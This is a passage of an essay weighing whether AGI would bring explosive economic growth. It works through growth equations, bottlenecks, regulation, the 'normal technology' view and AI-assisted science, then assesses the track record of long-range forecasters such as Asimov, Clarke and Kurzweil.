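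Different tests could therefore give opposite answers about the world after AGI. Laboratories might make a century's worth of discoveries in a decade while most people stayed in the same houses and sent their children to the same schools. A visitor from today would cope easily there. Or people might keep their homes, jobs and elections while AI systems made most of the important decisions. A visitor would find that world familiar, even though humans were no longer the main force in it.

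## Would AGI change the world that much, and how quickly?

For most of history, societies that produced more food could feed more people, and more people came up with more ideas for producing food. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses this loop to explain why economic growth sped up for thousands of years. World output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Another tenfold jump would take growth to 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth.

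According to Davidson, that jump hasn't come because the loop broke in about 1880. People in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they became richer, so more output no longer led to more people and more ideas. Income per person in those countries has grown about 2% a year since 1900. AI could restart the loop, because a richer economy could build more AI workers and researchers even if people didn't have more children.

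### When would growth speed up?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, describe an economy in which machines can do all the work, with one equation for output and another for new ideas:

$$Y = A K^{\beta}, \qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{-\phi} I_A^{\lambda}$$

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, and *K* is the stock of machines, including the computers that run AI workers. *β* determines how much output extra machines add. *I_A* is the amount spent on research, *λ* determines how much extra research helps, and *φ* determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves. Growth keeps speeding up if:

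$$\frac{\lambda}{\phi} + \beta > 1$$

Economists' best estimate of *λ*/*φ* for the American economy is about 0.32, so doubling research eventually improves technology by about 25%. If doubling the machines doubles output (*β* = 1), doubling both research and machines eventually multiplies output by about 2.5. There is then more output to invest per machine, so the next doubling takes less time. In today's economy *β* is closer to 0.3, because extra machines add much less output without extra people to use them.

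The table follows three economies through five doublings of machines and research. Each reinvests a fixed share of its output and has a constant human population. The first doubling takes 20 years, at the fast end of the 20–30 years that *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) gives for the world economy's current doubling time.

| Who does the work | *β* | Years taken by each doubling |
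|---|---|---|
| Mostly people | 0.3 | 20, 26, 34, 44, 57 |
| Machines, with returns exactly at the threshold | 0.68 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| Machines, with full returns | 1 | 20, 16, 13, 10, 8 |

In the last row, growth takes about 85 years to pass 30% a year. If the first doubling took five years instead of 20, growth would pass 30% in about nine years. So even if the condition on returns holds, the world might not change quickly unless the economy can build AI workers fast from the start.

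Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that speed separately, using a model with no new ideas at all. Growth exceeds 30% a year if the cost of an AI worker, *c*, is low enough for the share of output that people save, *s*:

$$c \le \$150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}$$

If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP per second, enough computing power to match it cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that price, people would have to save about 20% of output, which Western countries have often done. If the brain runs at 10^16 FLOP per second, the cost is $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produce. But Erdil and Besiroglu expect the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, so even the higher cost would fall below $10,000 within ten years.

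The calculation leaves out robots and assumes that chip prices don't rise as demand for AI workers rises. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American workforce. A large AI workforce would therefore need far more chips, and production may soon be unable to grow quickly.

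Taken literally, the last row of the table leads to infinite output after about 100 years, which can't happen. Genewein and colleagues expect any such acceleration to meet frictions and flatten into an S-shaped curve long before then. Nobody knows how high the curve would go, but Erdil and Besiroglu find room for considerable growth. Only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. If output could grow only in proportion to built-up land, it could still grow about 67-fold, which would take about 16 years at 30% a year.

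Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They report that Davidson gave explosive growth a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI exists. Erdil also expected automating remote work to take about 20 years, so someone can expect AGI fairly late and still think it will transform the economy.

### A century of progress in a decade

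*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a similar argument about technology instead of output. The world's research effort grows by about 4% a year. The paper estimates that AI companies could run 25 times as many AI researchers of a given ability each year as the year before, because models become about ten times more efficient and the computing power for running them grows 2.5-fold. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does little research. Once AI does as much research as people, the total would start growing far faster than it ever has.

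They use the same kind of equation for ideas, with *λ* at 0.75 and *φ* at 2.4. If research effort grows 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year:

$$\frac{0.75 \times 4\%}{2.4} = 1.25\%$$

For technology to improve ten times as fast straight away, research effort has to rise about 21.5-fold, because researchers increasingly duplicate one another's work. It then has to grow 40% a year as ideas get harder to find. Over a decade, the total increase is:

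$$10^{1/0.75} \times 1.4^{10} \approx 21.5 \times 29 \approx 620$$

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, training runs stop growing once AI matches human researchers, and AI doesn't set off accelerating progress in its own software. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. They calculate that this would bring more than 300 years of progress at today's pace. (Later in the paper they put the conservative increase at ten billion, which contradicts their own table, but the lower figure is already far more than their argument needs.)

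To show how fast this would be, they imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. People would have walked on the moon by mid-1929, and the United States would have dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project.

The calculation is weakest where it applies an equation based on decades of slowly growing research to a ten-million-fold increase. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favourable version in which each tenfold increase in research adds the same amount to the pace of progress instead of multiplying it. Technology would then be improving about 13 times as fast only by the end of the decade. The decade would contain roughly 70 years of progress, or about 35 if ideas also get harder to find at the rate they assume.

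Even 35 years of progress in ten years would be extraordinary. But one change to the equation lowers the estimate from over 300 years of progress to 35, and existing data can hardly test which version is right, because no field has ever gained researchers this quickly.

### How much can a few slow tasks hold back?

Both arguments assume that enough machines could replace any worker. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled what happens when some essential tasks are hard to automate. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary of the results, growth can stay limited even when automation is nearly complete.

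More than half of American men worked on farms in 1870, before machines and better methods made farming vastly more productive. People then spent their money on other things instead of eating vastly more food, and farming now accounts for less than 1% of American output. If AI makes most work nearly free, that work's share of the economy could shrink in the same way, leaving growth dependent on whatever AI can't do.

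Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how tight this limit would be. They assume that AI makes automated tasks effectively free and that all the people and equipment once used for them move to the remaining tasks. Output then rises by a factor of:

$$f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

Here *f* is the share of tasks that AI can't do cheaply. *ρ* is negative and measures how well more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Lower values mean tighter bottlenecks. Studies of how well machines replace workers in America suggest that *ρ* is between −0.14 and −1.2. The last column shows the factor in the same model if nobody can change tasks, which is $f^{1/\rho}$.

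| Share of tasks not automated | *ρ* | Increase in output if everyone moves | Increase if nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| 10% | −2 | 32-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 25% | −1 | 16-fold | 4-fold |
| 25% | −2 | 8-fold | 2-fold |

For growth to be at least 30% a year, a hundredfold increase would have to happen within 17 years, an eightfold increase within about eight, and a doubling within less than three. The speed of growth therefore depends heavily on whether an accountant who loses her job can become a nurse, as well as on how many tasks AI can do.

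If AGI means AI that does cognitive work, it could leave a much larger share of tasks to people. Work that could be done remotely earns people about $20 trillion a year, roughly a sixth of world output. If AI automated a sixth of all tasks and *ρ* were −1, output would rise by 44% if all the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, and by 20% if none did. Spread over ten years, even a 44% rise would add less than four percentage points a year to growth. That would be a remarkable boom, but for growth to get near 30% a year, AI would have to provide cheap robots or much better technology.

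Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the last tasks AI automates would matter most, because each one would remove a bottleneck for everything else. If AI took over the same number of tasks every year, growth would start slowly and become extremely fast near the end. Only very slow automation would prevent this. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year, but they think 30 to 40 years is about the slowest plausible transition.

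This reply is strong if AI can eventually do everything, but not if people permanently keep some essential tasks for themselves because they don't trust AI with important decisions or prefer other people. Erdil and Besiroglu think poor control over AI systems could leave a quarter of tasks to humans, which might be enough to prevent explosive growth if *ρ* is −2.

### Experiments and robots

Research also has slow tasks, such as waiting to see whether a drug harms anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by assuming that thinking makes up 70% of research and physical work and equipment the other 30%. If the physical part doesn't grow at all, the amount of thinking needed for a century of progress in a decade rises from 620 times today's level to:

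$$10^{1/(0.7 \times 0.75)} \times 1.57^{10} \approx 80 \times 92 \approx 7{,}400$$

They round this up to 10,000, which is still only a thousandth of the increase in their conservative scenario. But their equation assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If a trial takes three years no matter how many AI researchers plan it, the ten-thousandth researcher may add almost nothing.

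They also argue that fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance so quickly that the average across all fields would be a century of progress, even if medicine made none. This doesn't show that ordinary life would change much, since a century of progress in mathematics would not by itself cure anyone. They admit in a footnote that a fast-improving sector can shrink as a share of the economy, so averaging across fields doesn't give the growth of the whole economy.

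Their other reply is more convincing. With millions of years' worth of AI thinking, researchers could plan each experiment far better, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed about 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. But researchers can't learn everything a protein does in the body from its structure, and any drug they design using that structure still has to go through trials.

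Robots could speed up the physical work too. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated factories that can each build another factory in two years. If three-quarters of them do so and the rest make other goods, their number grows 1.75-fold every two years:

$$\sqrt{1.75} \approx 1.32$$

That is 32% a year. A $100,000 robot could work nearly round the clock and do $250,000 worth of manual work a year. After running costs of about $25,000 a year, it would pay for itself in a little over five months.

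That profit would shrink as more robots competed for the same work, and someone first has to make a robot that can do the job. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of 2025's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. Even if the factories grew 32% a year, they would take about 18 years to make up half the economy, assuming they started at 1% of it and the rest grew 3% a year.

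### Would rules and slow adoption prevent it?

Governments could limit the size of training runs, restrict the data that companies may use, or require people to supervise AI in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the gains from AI would be very large and better algorithms would keep lowering the cost of training it. They compare the problem to controlling nuclear weapons, which countries have managed only imperfectly.

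Their historical example is England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took machines, blueprints and workers abroad anyway, and Parliament had given up by the 1840s. The example shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading between countries. Rules about using it at home may work much better, because a hospital would find it harder to bring in an AI surgeon secretly than smugglers did to take blueprints abroad.

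Competition between countries is a better reason to doubt that regulation would last. If a country with a tenth of world output allowed AI to do everything and grew 30% a year while the others grew 3%, it would produce more than all the others combined after about nine years. Other governments would probably relax their rules well before then. For regulation to last, every major economy would have to keep similar limits for decades, and governments would need increasingly close surveillance as AI became cheaper.

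Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI's effects would be slow even without such limits. They argue that AI is a normal technology. Genewein and colleagues summarise this view as predicting effects that are profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, because companies have to reorganise their work, customers have to trust the results, and laws have to change. On this view, faster progress in laboratories makes only a limited difference.

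Steve Newman accepts that these obstacles are real but thinks they only cause delay. In Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, he argues that AI may become the first technology that is more adaptable than people. Workers displaced by earlier machines could move to jobs that hadn't been automated, but AI could eventually learn the new jobs faster than the workers. He predicts that this adaptability, together with capable robots and better materials and manufacturing, will bring about an "Unrecognizable Age", probably within 50 years. However, he often argues that people overestimate what AI will do in the next few years.

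He imagines a trillion-dollar project that lands 10,000 robots on the asteroid Ceres in 2055. They double their number every year until 2065 and every six months after that:

$$10{,}000 \times 2^{10} \times 2^{20} \approx 10^{13}$$

By 2075 there are ten trillion robots, and as many digital minds doing research in data centres beside them. Planning laws don't apply on Ceres, and nobody there loses a job.

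The scenario shows that rapid growth doesn't have to happen through existing companies, but it takes the hardest part for granted, which is that robots could make every component they need, including advanced chips, from material mined on an asteroid. Newman's dates are also consistent with the normal-technology view for the next 30 years, since AI could spread slowly through hospitals and offices before the first robot reached Ceres.

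One of Newman's readers also questioned whether AI is becoming more adaptable. When a model can't do a task, users usually have to wait for a new one. The reader's father found that GPT-4o turned his handwritten documents into gibberish, while Gemini 3 transcribed them well enough to be useful. People can learn new tasks themselves, so progress that depends on releasing new models may not cross Newman's threshold.

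### Is a moderate outcome plausible?

In *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, MichaelDickens (2026) thinks that either AI progress will slow down, perhaps because people choose to stop it, or superintelligent AI will make the world radically strange. He is writing for animal-welfare campaigners, some of whom expect AI to solve the technical problems of growing meat without animals while today's regulations and farming lobbies stay in place. He sees "no plausible middle ground" in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming persists.

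He reasons that AGI would speed up science and would also be better than people at everything they do, including campaigning and making policy. Anyone who predicts that it will make cultivated meat cheap is already predicting an enormous change, and has no good reason to assume that politics won't change too. Even if AI never gets beyond the level of a 99th-percentile person, he expects close to 100% unemployment.

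He is right that it is inconsistent to assume revolutionary technology and unchanged institutions without giving a reason. But people who expect institutions to change slowly often give one, such as the time it takes to pass laws or earn trust. AI could also match a skilled person's ability but cost more for some tasks, especially if chips are scarce. People would then keep doing those tasks.

The growth models also allow many moderate outcomes. If AI multiplied output eightfold, as in the last row of the bottleneck table, and this took 25 years, growth would average 8.7% a year. That would be very fast by historical standards but not explosive, and China has sustained growth of around 10%. Dickens could answer that superintelligence would arrive during those 25 years and remove the bottlenecks. His conclusion therefore depends on how quickly superintelligence follows AGI and whether it can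 get around physical limits.

Some commenters on his post doubted that every technology people have imagined would arrive together. The blogger titotal pointed out that someone from 1965 would be surprised to find immensely powerful computers in people's pockets and no human spaceflight beyond the moon. Another commenter, Hazo, noted that many people want their meat to be natural, and AI might help farmers provide it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI could bring a series of transformative changes in different areas instead of a single leap, in which case the world might spend years in the kind of mixed state that Dickens considers implausible.

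### What has AI changed so far?

AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment yet, as most forecasters expected. Workers did 5.7% of their tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025, according to the figures Todd used to score his forecasts. The leading AI companies' $100 billion in annual revenue is about a thousandth of world output, so even if all of it were new production, it would be hard to see in the statistics.

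This won't stay true for long if their revenue keeps growing as it did in 2026. At that rate, 5.5-fold a year, it would reach about 0.5% of world output after one year and over 2% after two. Some of that revenue would replace other spending, so output wouldn't rise by the same amount. For the normal-technology view to hold, revenue growth would probably have to slow well before then.

Statistics also miss some of AI's benefits, because many people use it without paying. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised American growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2014. Free AI would have to be far more valuable than free content was for the statistics to miss a major acceleration in growth.

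Individual workers, including Anthropic's staff, often report much larger gains than their organisations achieve, so OpenAI's evidence on science needs careful reading. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who used ChatGPT through a programme for academics. More than half of the average scientist's messages were about reading or writing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that requests for AI to carry out research from start to finish made up only 0.4% of messages.

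OpenAI also asked participants to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. Of the 250 who answered, 97.6% expected it to come sooner with AI, 72% at least three years sooner and 21.6% seven to ten years sooner. The median respondent therefore expected to wait between three and seven years, a speedup of about 1.4 to 3.3 times, whereas a century of progress in a decade would be a tenfold speedup and cut the wait to one year.

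The survey measured what scientists expect, and nobody has yet observed those discoveries arriving early. Participants also estimated that their work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. But they had applied for extra access to ChatGPT and then volunteered for the survey, so they were probably more enthusiastic about ChatGPT than most scientists. Their answers about what limits their research may be more useful. About 52% chose a shortage of time or staff, which AI might relieve, 44% chose funding, and 26% chose the difficulty of checking or reproducing results. Liao and colleagues warn that speeding up some tasks may do little for science if other tasks remain bottlenecks.

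Economists have mostly expected steady growth. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find in 2021, their average forecast for growth in output per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and every one of them gave a 90% chance that it would stay below 5%. The survey's organisers showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century and didn't prompt them to consider advanced AI, so their answers are better evidence of what economists expect from ordinary progress than of what they would expect from AGI.

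### Which observations would tell these views apart?

GDP will not show at first which view is right, because nearly every view predicts modest growth in the early years. If automated factories made up 1% of the economy and grew 32% a year, they would add only about 0.3 percentage points to growth in the first year. Economists would have trouble telling that apart from the effect of a good harvest or a fall in the price of oil. Other signs could show sooner which view is right.

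| What to watch | Explosive growth on the way | Lasting bottlenecks | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between a new AI ability and its wide use | Falls to months | Falls for software but not for physical work | Stays at years or decades |
| New medical treatments | Reach patients much faster | Pile up while waiting for trials | Increase gradually |
| Wages for work AI can't do | Rise until AI takes over that work too | Rise and stay high | Change slowly |
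| Automated factories | Double in number every few years with little human help | Depend on parts or skills that only people can supply | Spread no faster than earlier machinery |

Medicine may provide one of the earliest tests. Suppose AI multiplies the number of promising drugs tenfold within a few years. If the number of approved drugs later rises almost as much, physical experiments and regulators limit progress less than the critics think. If it rises by only a fifth, MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation must overstate how well extra thinking can replace experiments, at least in medicine. Trials take years, so researchers would need to allow for that delay before drawing either conclusion.

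Adoption rates are also hard to interpret, because companies might be slow to use AI simply because it isn't good enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be best supported if most companies still hadn't adopted AI ten years after a system could legally and reliably do a job more cheaply than people. The strongest evidence against it would be companies that had barely used AI handing over most of their office work within a year or two of such a system becoming available.

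## Why is a society after AGI hard to picture?

Economists can calculate how fast output might grow after AGI without knowing what people would buy, who would make the laws or what children would learn at school. Those details are much harder to foresee. Some of the reasons are specific to AI, while others apply to any forecast made decades ahead. People have made such long-range forecasts for long enough that we can check how many came true.

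### Can anyone predict a smarter mind?

AGI might lead to minds greater than ours. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called the arrival of such minds "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, had noticed the problem among his fellow writers. They had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but came to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because careful extrapolation led them to superhuman minds within decades, and they couldn't describe what came next.

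The usual argument is that anyone who could work out every decision of a much smarter mind would have to be just as smart. One reply is that a beginner can't predict the next move of a top chess program, but can predict with great confidence that it will win. Similarly, if people ask a superhuman AI to cure malaria and nothing physical prevents it, we can expect a cure without knowing how it will work.

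The reply is partly right, but it depends on knowing what the AI is trying to do. We know this in chess because the aim is fixed, but a society contains billions of people who want different things. The beginner also can't predict the winner when two top programs play each other, and a society after AGI would presumably be similar, with powerful AI in the hands of rival companies and governments. Even if we were sure that AI systems would achieve their goals, we would still have to guess whose goals they would be pursuing.

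Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" one is like a human mind but faster. At a million times human speed, it would do about 19,000 years of human thinking in a week. A "strongly superhuman" one would differ in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would ever add up to one human insight.

A large number of fast AI systems at human level would be closer to the weak kind of superhuman intelligence. We know something about what large groups of people achieve with plenty of time, so MacAskill and Moorhouse could estimate AI's effect on science by treating it as extra researchers. The point past which Vinge thought we can't picture the future therefore comes after AGI, and how long after depends on how quickly much smarter systems follow.

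Vinge still made predictions about the years before the wall. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, and superhuman intelligence to arrive within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. He also said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and that range still has a few years left.

### Ten guesses at once

Describing a whole society takes many guesses, and like Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps to AGI, they all have to come out right. Suppose a forecaster makes ten independent guesses about life after AGI, such as whether most adults have jobs and whether people routinely live to 120, and each has an 80% chance of being correct. The chance that all ten hold is:

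$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$$

If a forecaster makes ten independent guesses about society after AGI, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. The chance of getting at least seven right is 88%, but one wrong guess can matter more than the other nine. If the forecaster correctly predicts homes, food and medicine but wrongly assumes that people still run the government, the picture is badly misleading.

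In practice, guesses about the future are often connected, which can make them more likely to all be right than if they were independent. But one mistake can then spoil several other guesses. Newman points out in *We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be* that if nobody has to work, there is no rush hour. Someone who forecast traffic by considering only self-driving cars would miss that, and would probably misjudge house prices in city centres too.

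A forecaster could understand each of ten inventions perfectly and still overlook how they combine, because ten inventions form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Luu's *futurist predictions* gives an example. The futurist Patrick Dixon was roughly right about how cheap telephone lines would become, and concluded that homes would have many of them. He also expected mobile phones to spread even faster than they did. Each forecast was reasonable alone, but a household with several mobile phones has little use for extra lines.

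### People change along with their tools

Forecasters also have to guess what people will want and what they will accept. A 1983 article on the future of marriage calculated that if married American women aged 25 to 44 kept moving into paid work at the pace of 1960 to 1980, they would match the rate for married men, 97.1%, in fifteen years. *What we got wrong*, from the EU's Institute for Security Studies, uses this as an example of assuming that a recent trend will continue at the same pace. More women did take paid work after 1983, but their rate levelled off far below that of men.

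The designer Jacque Fresco tried to avoid such mistakes in 1969 by working out the future from the values people would hold. He never explained how anyone could know those values, and assumed they would match his own. Luu found that none of Fresco's predictions whose dates had passed were accurate.

AI companions raise the same difficulty today. Newman expects people to be able to summon witty, attentive artificial friends, but has no idea whether most will find them irresistible. He recalls that software designers added points and rewards to everything after the online game Farmville succeeded. Farmville's success turned out to depend on a small number of very susceptible players, and most people never became addicted. A designer who knew exactly how the game worked could still have misjudged how the public would respond.

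### Analogies and utopias

When people don't know what a new technology will do, they compare it with something they know. Newman borrows an example from Derek Thompson of The Atlantic, who imagines someone looking at an early English steam engine in 1780. The observer correctly calls it a device for pumping water out of coal mines, but misses that steam power will let the economy grow much faster than the population. Thompson thinks a writer of the time who described it in terms of this growth could have predicted the future.

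In 1780 nobody had a good way to tell that the steam pump would transform the economy when so many other useful machines had not. Even a writer who knew it would speed up growth would have struggled to foresee climate change, or factories that could equip armies for a world war.

Newman thinks comparisons with earlier labour-saving machines are misleading because those machines replaced only some jobs. He writes that a rocket that reaches 99% of orbital speed falls back to Earth, while a slightly more powerful one can explore the solar system. The analogy fits only if automating the last few tasks matters as much as the last bit of speed, as it does in Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model.

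Newman's own picture of the future shows how hard it is to imagine one without familiar features. In it, a competitor launches a product at 2:00 in the morning, and customers' AI representatives call the chief executive's office at 2:01 for a response. Comedians on *Saturday Night Live* make fun of people who ignore their AI's advice. AI does nearly all the work in this world, yet there are still chief executives, product launches and weekly television. Newman deliberately assumes that people keep their official positions, to show the least strange world that such AI could bring, but readers who remember the scene may forget that assumption.

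Someone who pictured a good future correctly might still have trouble persuading anyone to want it. Karnofsky has observed that descriptions of utopia tend to repel readers, and Vinge's best case suggests why. In it people can live almost forever, but he thinks a mind that never grew would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. To avoid that, it would have to keep growing until it had little in common with the person it started as. Cold Takes describes conscious "digital people" who might live without disease or poverty, but someone could also copy, speed up or reset them. Many readers would probably refuse such a life before hearing about its benefits.

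Dismay at a predicted future is poor evidence about whether it will happen. A farmer in 1750 might have been appalled to learn that his descendants would work indoors for strangers and live hundreds of miles from their parents, but they did so anyway. Dismay can still distort forecasts, because writers who want to keep their readers have a reason to leave out the strangest parts.

### How did earlier long-range forecasts turn out?

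People predicted the early 21st century in great detail, so we can see how much these difficulties mattered in practice. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports on a study he commissioned from the research firm Arb. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein as its subjects because they were the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, and so were famous for their stories rather than their forecasts.

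Arb collected 475 files covering about a third of the three men's non-fiction and none of their fiction, pulled out every prediction that involved technology, and paid contractors to help score them. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The last column counts ambiguous predictions and near misses as wrong.

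| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out ambiguous | Share right, stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. That same year, Clarke foresaw that satellites would let someone do business from Bali as easily as from London, but in 1949 he had expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein predicted both that the common cold would be conquered and that people would still be looking for a cure.

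Professional futurists did about as well as Clarke. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) examines a 1967 book that the military strategist Herman Kahn wrote with Anthony Wiener. Karnofsky reports that in a 2002 review, Richard Albright judged about 45% of the book's forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser read Kahn and Wiener as being 90–95% confident, which would make them wrong at least five times as often as they expected.

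Luu found that people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists did much worse. Many of their predictions were too vague or too distant to score. Of the three he could grade properly, Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%.

For comparison, Luu chose a few people he remembered as good forecasters, which he admits could bias the result. The software engineer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine predictions from 2004 right, though most looked only five to ten years ahead. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims. That is an excellent record, but someone who always bets against drastic change would fail to predict it.

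Politics seems harder to predict than technology. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' accuracy on political and economic questions fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. A later study by Tetlock and colleagues made the task easier by asking experts to forecast things that change slowly, up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change.

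Luu suggests a reason for the difference. In 1980, someone could reasonably have guessed that computers would keep getting smaller and faster until a handheld one outperformed the supercomputers of that time. The Arab Spring, by contrast, began through a series of coincidences, even though the conditions for it had existed for years.

AGI could shorten these limits. If forecasting accuracy depends on how much the world changes rather than how many years pass, a tenfold speed-up in change would shrink a five-year limit to six months.

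### Why do reviewers reach different verdicts?

Karnofsky concludes that past futurists did fine, while Luu concludes that they did badly. Kurzweil's score, for example, depends heavily on the reviewer's choices. His supporters credit him with 127 correct or nearly correct predictions out of 147, or 86%. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that one of them cited and counted four out of 59, or 7%.

Even the same set of ratings can give different results, depending on how one combines them. Volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Pooling all the ratings gives 12% "true", the figure Luu says Karnofsky relied on. Luu objects that the pooled figure is meaningless because volunteers chose which predictions to skip. If one averages the ratings for each prediction instead, only three of the 105 round to "true".

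Luu's objection is sound, but when ratings are averaged, a single doubter can pull a prediction out of the "true" group and a single supporter can pull one out of the "false" group. Luu's method counts only 32 predictions, or 30%, as false, whereas 52% of the pooled ratings were false. Most of Kurzweil's predictions fall between the two groups and shouldn't be counted as wrong.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a prediction. Arb credited Asimov for saying that people "may well" make full use of computers to help human creativity. Luu would leave this out because no outcome could have proved it false. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that interplanetary travel "is waiting at your front door". Readers could take this as either a forecast of cheap tickets to other planets or a claim that money was the only obstacle.

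*Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, a small test by Jonny Spicer of the forecasting organisation Sage, suggests that such disagreements are common. Spicer had a language model find and score the predictions in one Asimov article, using much the same scoring rules as Arb. Arb had also scored ten of the predictions the model found, and the model gave seven of them the same score. Ten predictions are too few to measure the disagreement precisely, but errors on that scale could easily change a hit rate by ten percentage points.

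The two samples themselves also differ. Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein beat the futurists in his sample even when near misses count as wrong. Kurzweil applied exponential growth to nearly everything, and when a bold forecaster relies on one big idea, many of the predictions fail together.

Finally, Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can make surprising predictions about the distant future that sometimes come true, while Luu asks which methods are reliable enough to plan around. A hit rate of 40% could be high enough to answer yes to Karnofsky's question and still be much too low for planning.

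How often a random guess would have succeeded also matters. Arb rated 21 of Asimov's clearly right or wrong predictions as difficult, and Asimov got ten of them right. That would be remarkable if each had a one-in-ten chance, because guessing would have produced about two, but guessing would have produced about ten if each had an even chance. We can't be sure which is closer, because Arb's scorers rated the difficulty decades later, when they already knew what had happened.

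### What could people foresee?

Arb's figures let readers compare predictions about what technology could do with predictions about how it would affect the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives the totals for all predictions and for technology alone, so subtracting the second from the first leaves the totals for predictions about effects.

| Author | Share right on what technology could do | Share right on its economic and cultural effects |
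|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 41% | 19% |
| All three | 51% | 35% |

All three authors predicted technology better than they predicted society. The exact gap is uncertain, because the samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small and predictions about society may be harder to score. But the individual cases fit this pattern. Dixon, for example, was right that telephone lines would get cheaper but wrong about what people would do with them.

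People who understood how a technology worked had an advantage in predicting its future. Around 2000, Kurzweil extended the curve of past progress and predicted that computing would improve at an ever faster rate. According to Luu, lecturers were already teaching undergraduates that chips would soon stop getting faster in the old way. But knowledge wasn't always enough. Steve Ballmer had all the information available to the head of Microsoft, and he still saw "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

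Forecasts based on physical limits have also been fairly safe. Some of Heinlein's few correct forecasts were of this kind, such as that there would be no time travel. But limits show only what can't happen, and growth often stops well before reaching them. Forecasters can also overlook a limit that later becomes important. In 1990, Kurzweil wrote that computer chips used insignificant amounts of electricity, but the power supply may now limit how many AI chips companies can run.

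Timing has been much harder to predict. In 2001, Kurzweil claimed that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year. He expected the annual gain to exceed a full year within a decade, which he thought would let people live indefinitely. The actual gain then was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016, he had moved the date from 2011 to 2029.

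Pessimists made the same mistake. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and he later changed this to "1970s and 1980s". Recent forecasts about AI have been too late about test scores and too early about machines replacing workers.

So a forecast that AI will eventually write most software more cheaply than people can is more reliable than a forecast of the year it will happen. Predictions about how former programmers will spend their days, or whom they will vote for, are less reliable than either.

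## How do people try to describe such a society, and what have they found?

Forecasters have a poor record on social change, but people still try to describe life after AGI in some detail. William MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that they can either start from what AI will be able to do and work out what would change over the next decade, or start from a future that seems good and ask how people might fail to reach it.

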